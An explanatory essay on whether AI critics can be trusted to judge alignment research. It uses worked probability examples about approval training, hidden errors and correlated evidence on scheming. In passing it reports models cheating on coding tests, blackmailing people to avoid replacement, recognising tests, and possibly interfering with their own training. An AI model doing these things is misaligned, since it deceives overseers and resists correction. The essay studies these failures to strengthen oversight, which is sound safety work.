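An invented example shows how training on approval can reduce errors at first and then increase them. Suppose that 75% of an AI's papers are sound, 20% contain an obvious error, and 5% contain a hidden error that makes the result look more impressive. Reviewers approve 60% of the sound papers, 10% of those with an obvious error, and 90% of those with a hidden error. Each round of training scales each kind of paper's share in proportion to its approval rate.

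| Rounds of training | Papers with an obvious error | Papers with a hidden error | Papers with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 8.7% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 13.0% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 18.3% | 18.4% |
| 5 | almost none | 33.6% | 33.6% |

One round halves the share of flawed papers, but after five rounds the share is higher than at the start, even though reviewers rarely see an obvious error.

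This happens only because reviewers approve papers with hidden errors more often than sound ones. If they approved both equally often, the share with hidden errors would level off at about 6%. A preference for flawed papers is plausible when the error exaggerates a result, since reviewers tend to like strong results, but less plausible when the error doesn't affect how impressive the paper looks.

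Reviewers share the preference for papers with hidden errors, so an AI critic trained to predict their approval will learn it, and testing the critic against similar reviewers won't reveal it. Random disagreement between reviewers doesn't cause this problem, because it mostly averages out over thousands of verdicts.

Disagreement between reviewers makes the problem harder to notice, though. A better critic that rejected the papers with hidden errors would score lower on such a test. Since reviewers contradict each other so often, developers would have trouble telling whether this critic was unusually perceptive or just unreliable.

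Disagreement among experts is useful in that it shows developers a question is open, such as whether an experiment is relevant to scheming. If the experts all make the same mistake, developers get no such warning.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

Even if reviewers caught every error in every paper, developers could still draw the wrong conclusion from the papers as a whole. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each give some evidence that a model isn't scheming, but that all depend on the same theory of why models behave as they do. A simpler example of a shared assumption is that models behave in tests as they do in real use.

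Suppose developers initially think there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. Each of the ten papers reports a different test. A model that isn't scheming passes every test. There is a 10% chance that a scheming model can recognise tests, in which case it passes them all. If it can't, it passes each one half the time.

The probability that a scheming model passes a single test is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1, or 0.55. If the papers were independent, the probability that it passes all ten would be 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%. The correct probability is

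0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 = 0.101

or about 10%, because a model that recognises one test recognises all of them. The odds of scheming start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying them by 0.101 gives 0.025, which is a probability of about 2.5%.

| Tests passed | Probability of scheming if the papers were independent | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
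| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 100 | practically zero | 2.4% |

Treating the ten papers as independent makes the risk look almost 40 times lower than it is. None of the papers contains an error, and each gives the right amount of evidence on its own, so even an AI reviewer that had found every planted error in every earlier test would find nothing to correct in them.

Writing more papers of the same kind hardly helps, because a hundred would provide about as much evidence as the ten do, which is about as much as four independent papers. Studying the assumption they share would help much more. If one further study reduced the chance that a scheming model can recognise tests from 10% to 1%, the probability of scheming after the ten tests would fall from 2.5% to 0.3%. Relying on different assumptions also helps. If five papers depended on this assumption and five on an unrelated one that was equally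 likely to be false, the probability would be 0.4%.

Real assessments are harder because the researchers have no list of shared assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the connections can also change. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once. Developers could ask an AI to pick a few key papers to leave less to combine, but then they would have to trust its choice.

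### An overall assessment under review

AI developers already write overall safety assessments. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims. One is that the models probably don't conceal strong abilities, and another is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which could plausibly weaken both claims at once.

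METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

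The two organisations reached the same verdict for different reasons, and the difference matters a great deal for the next model. If METR is right, a more capable model could be dangerous even with the same safeguards and training. If we compared only the verdicts, we would record only that the organisations agreed. An AI critic that had learned to predict verdicts could also get this one right without detecting the difference in reasons.

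The review wasn't a fully independent check either. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, although the company made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Reviewers who rely on evidence a company collected will share any errors in it.

METR's work on a related subject shows that more access doesn't necessarily settle such questions. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined extensive confidential data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk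 Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

Anthropic's report also contains Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. An AI may be a poor judge of work by its own developer or by copies of itself, and some evidence suggests a similar problem in ordinary research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the research group Epoch AI tests models on its staff's own tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

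This is a warning against letting a model make the final judgement on its own research. But Epoch decided which work was better, so the finding depends on human judgement too. The models may have missed faults in their own work, or may have used different priorities from Epoch's staff when judging it. To find out which, researchers could ask people at several other organisations to compare a model's work with the human work, without telling them which was which.

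### Are people any better?

People make these kinds of mistake too. They have to guess what a test implies about a dangerous situation, and they share assumptions with their colleagues. Carlsmith stresses that automated researchers only need to match the best human experts to be very useful. If human judgement of alignment research is poor, refusing to use AI won't improve it. A fair test would compare an AI critic with the people who would otherwise review the research, in the time they would have.

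Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has these problems but argue that AI research will have them to a greater degree. Their claim that AI research is more correlated has some support from peer review, where AI reviewers repeat one another's criticisms more than people do. But six models together found noticeably more planted errors than the best system alone. An assessment that used both people and models from several developers might therefore be less correlated than one written by a single human team.

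Developers can also give AI research less weight than human research. This is sensible, but the right discount depends on what the papers have in common, which developers don't know. In the example of the ten papers, counting each as 40% of an independent paper gives roughly the right answer. But a hundred such papers would still be worth only about four independent ones, so counting them as forty would make the estimated risk far too low.

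A more hopeful reply is that science has advanced despite constant disagreement, and that alignment research does get feedback from failures. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to cheat on coding tests and that most models of the time would blackmail people to avoid being replaced. His team made new training data to address the blackmail and similar behaviour, without first needing agreement on a theory of misalignment. He reports that this behaviour fell to almost zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

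How reassuring this is depends on whether dangerous failures will appear in a mild form before a severe one. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is strongest for a model that behaves well until it can take control. Carlsmith grants that nobody can safely give a model that ability just to see what it does, but he doesn't think this makes prediction impossible. He gives the example of his friend Bob, who he can be confident wouldn't stab him even if he has never handed Bob a knife. The comparison works because he has a lot of evidence about Bob from situations where Bob wasn't pretending. For an AI that can recognise tests, researchers would first need to show that they have such evidence.

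### Using a critic without trusting it

An AI critic can help people without being better than they are. Leike describes an experiment in which a model's criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws than they found unaided, even though the model wasn't superhuman at the task. People could check each criticism and ignore the bad ones.

Criticism from humans can also be useful without anyone establishing that the critics have better judgement than the people they criticise. One example is METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report, published in May 2026. METR didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and then prepared an updated review to cover changes that it expected Anthropic to make.

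An unvalidated critic is dangerous when people treat a lack of objections as approval. Suppose that 20% of papers contain a fatal error and that a critic finds 70% of such errors without raising false alarms. If it finds nothing wrong with a paper, the probability of a fatal error falls from 20% to 7%. But if the errors are of a kind it finds only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 18%. A clean review would then be almost worthless, and a high score on other kinds of error would hide this.

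Developers can therefore start using AI critics to find problems well before they know how good the critics are. But they need evidence about what a critic misses before they use it to clear a model for deployment.

### How could researchers test a critic?

Bowkis and colleagues propose testing supervision methods on questions that experts in a field can judge but other people can't. Carlsmith suggests string theory as one such field. Researchers could give physicists from other fields an AI that knows string theory and see whether these physicists reach the same answers as string theorists. If the AI's help made them much more accurate, that would be evidence that people can use an AI to judge work beyond their own ability.

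This approach uses the specialists' answers as the answer key, so it works best where they have good reasons to agree. It also tests only ignorance of things somebody else knows, such as that of a physicist working outside their field. The experts who believed in the aether lacked an idea that nobody had yet had, and a method that helps with the first kind of ignorance may not help with the second.

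Research that finished after a model's training ended could supply a better answer key. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an AI the meeting notes, drafts and code from such a project and comparing how well it and human researchers continue the work. A critic could also read the early plans and raise objections, and the later results would show which ones mattered. Suitable projects are limited in number, and each new model makes some of them unusable. Researchers could use older models, for which more projects qualify, but the results might not apply to newer ones. Projects with a clear outcome also depend least on fuzzy judgement.

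Other proposals would make the judgement itself easier. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right, ideally by checking a single point that would settle the dispute. Researchers can test this by having one system defend an answer they know is false. Decomposition splits a question into smaller ones that people can answer more reliably. Carlsmith doubts that it will always work, since a large team of untrained people probably couldn't evaluate new string theory research, no matter how small the pieces were. He also cites a 2020 experiment by the research organisation Ought in which splitting up coding tasks was less efficient than giving them to one person.

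Bowkis and colleagues raise two further problems. Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another, and somebody has to combine the answers. In the example of the ten papers, a team could divide the work perfectly, judge every paper correctly and still underestimate the risk by a factor of 40 when combining the results.

They therefore suggest testing directly whether an AI can combine related evidence by asking it to forecast events that depend on one another. Suppose ten opinion polls each have a 90% chance of naming the right winner in a different region. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 35%. If they all rely on the same method and are right or wrong together, the chance is 90%. An AI that gave the same answer in both cases would be unsafe to use for an overall safety assessment. Forecasters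 can score this skill against real outcomes without a panel of experts, but an AI that understands polls may not recognise a shared assumption in alignment research.

An AI could also condense a large body of research into a few new papers that people have time to check. Bowkis and colleagues would score the new papers by how well another AI could use them to predict the conclusions of the originals. This rewards faithful summaries even if the original conclusions were wrong.

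Their proposal to hide errors in a whole body of research may be the closest match to the problem. One team would use an AI to plant the errors, and another would look for them with AI help. This goes further than planting an error in a single paper, because the flaw could be an assumption that makes several sound papers fail together. Carlsmith suggests a similar test for conceptual work, in which researchers write subtly bad philosophical arguments and see whether AI help lets people find the mistakes.

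Researchers could give half the teams a set of papers with a hidden shared assumption and the other half a similar set without one, then ask each team for the probability that the model is scheming. A good AI critic would make teams less confident only when the assumption is present, so the test would rule out critics that lower confidence regardless of what the papers contain. If teams found the assumption 30% of the time unaided and 60% of the time with AI help, about 40 attempts with help and 40 without would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result would apply only to assumptions that somebody had already thought to question.
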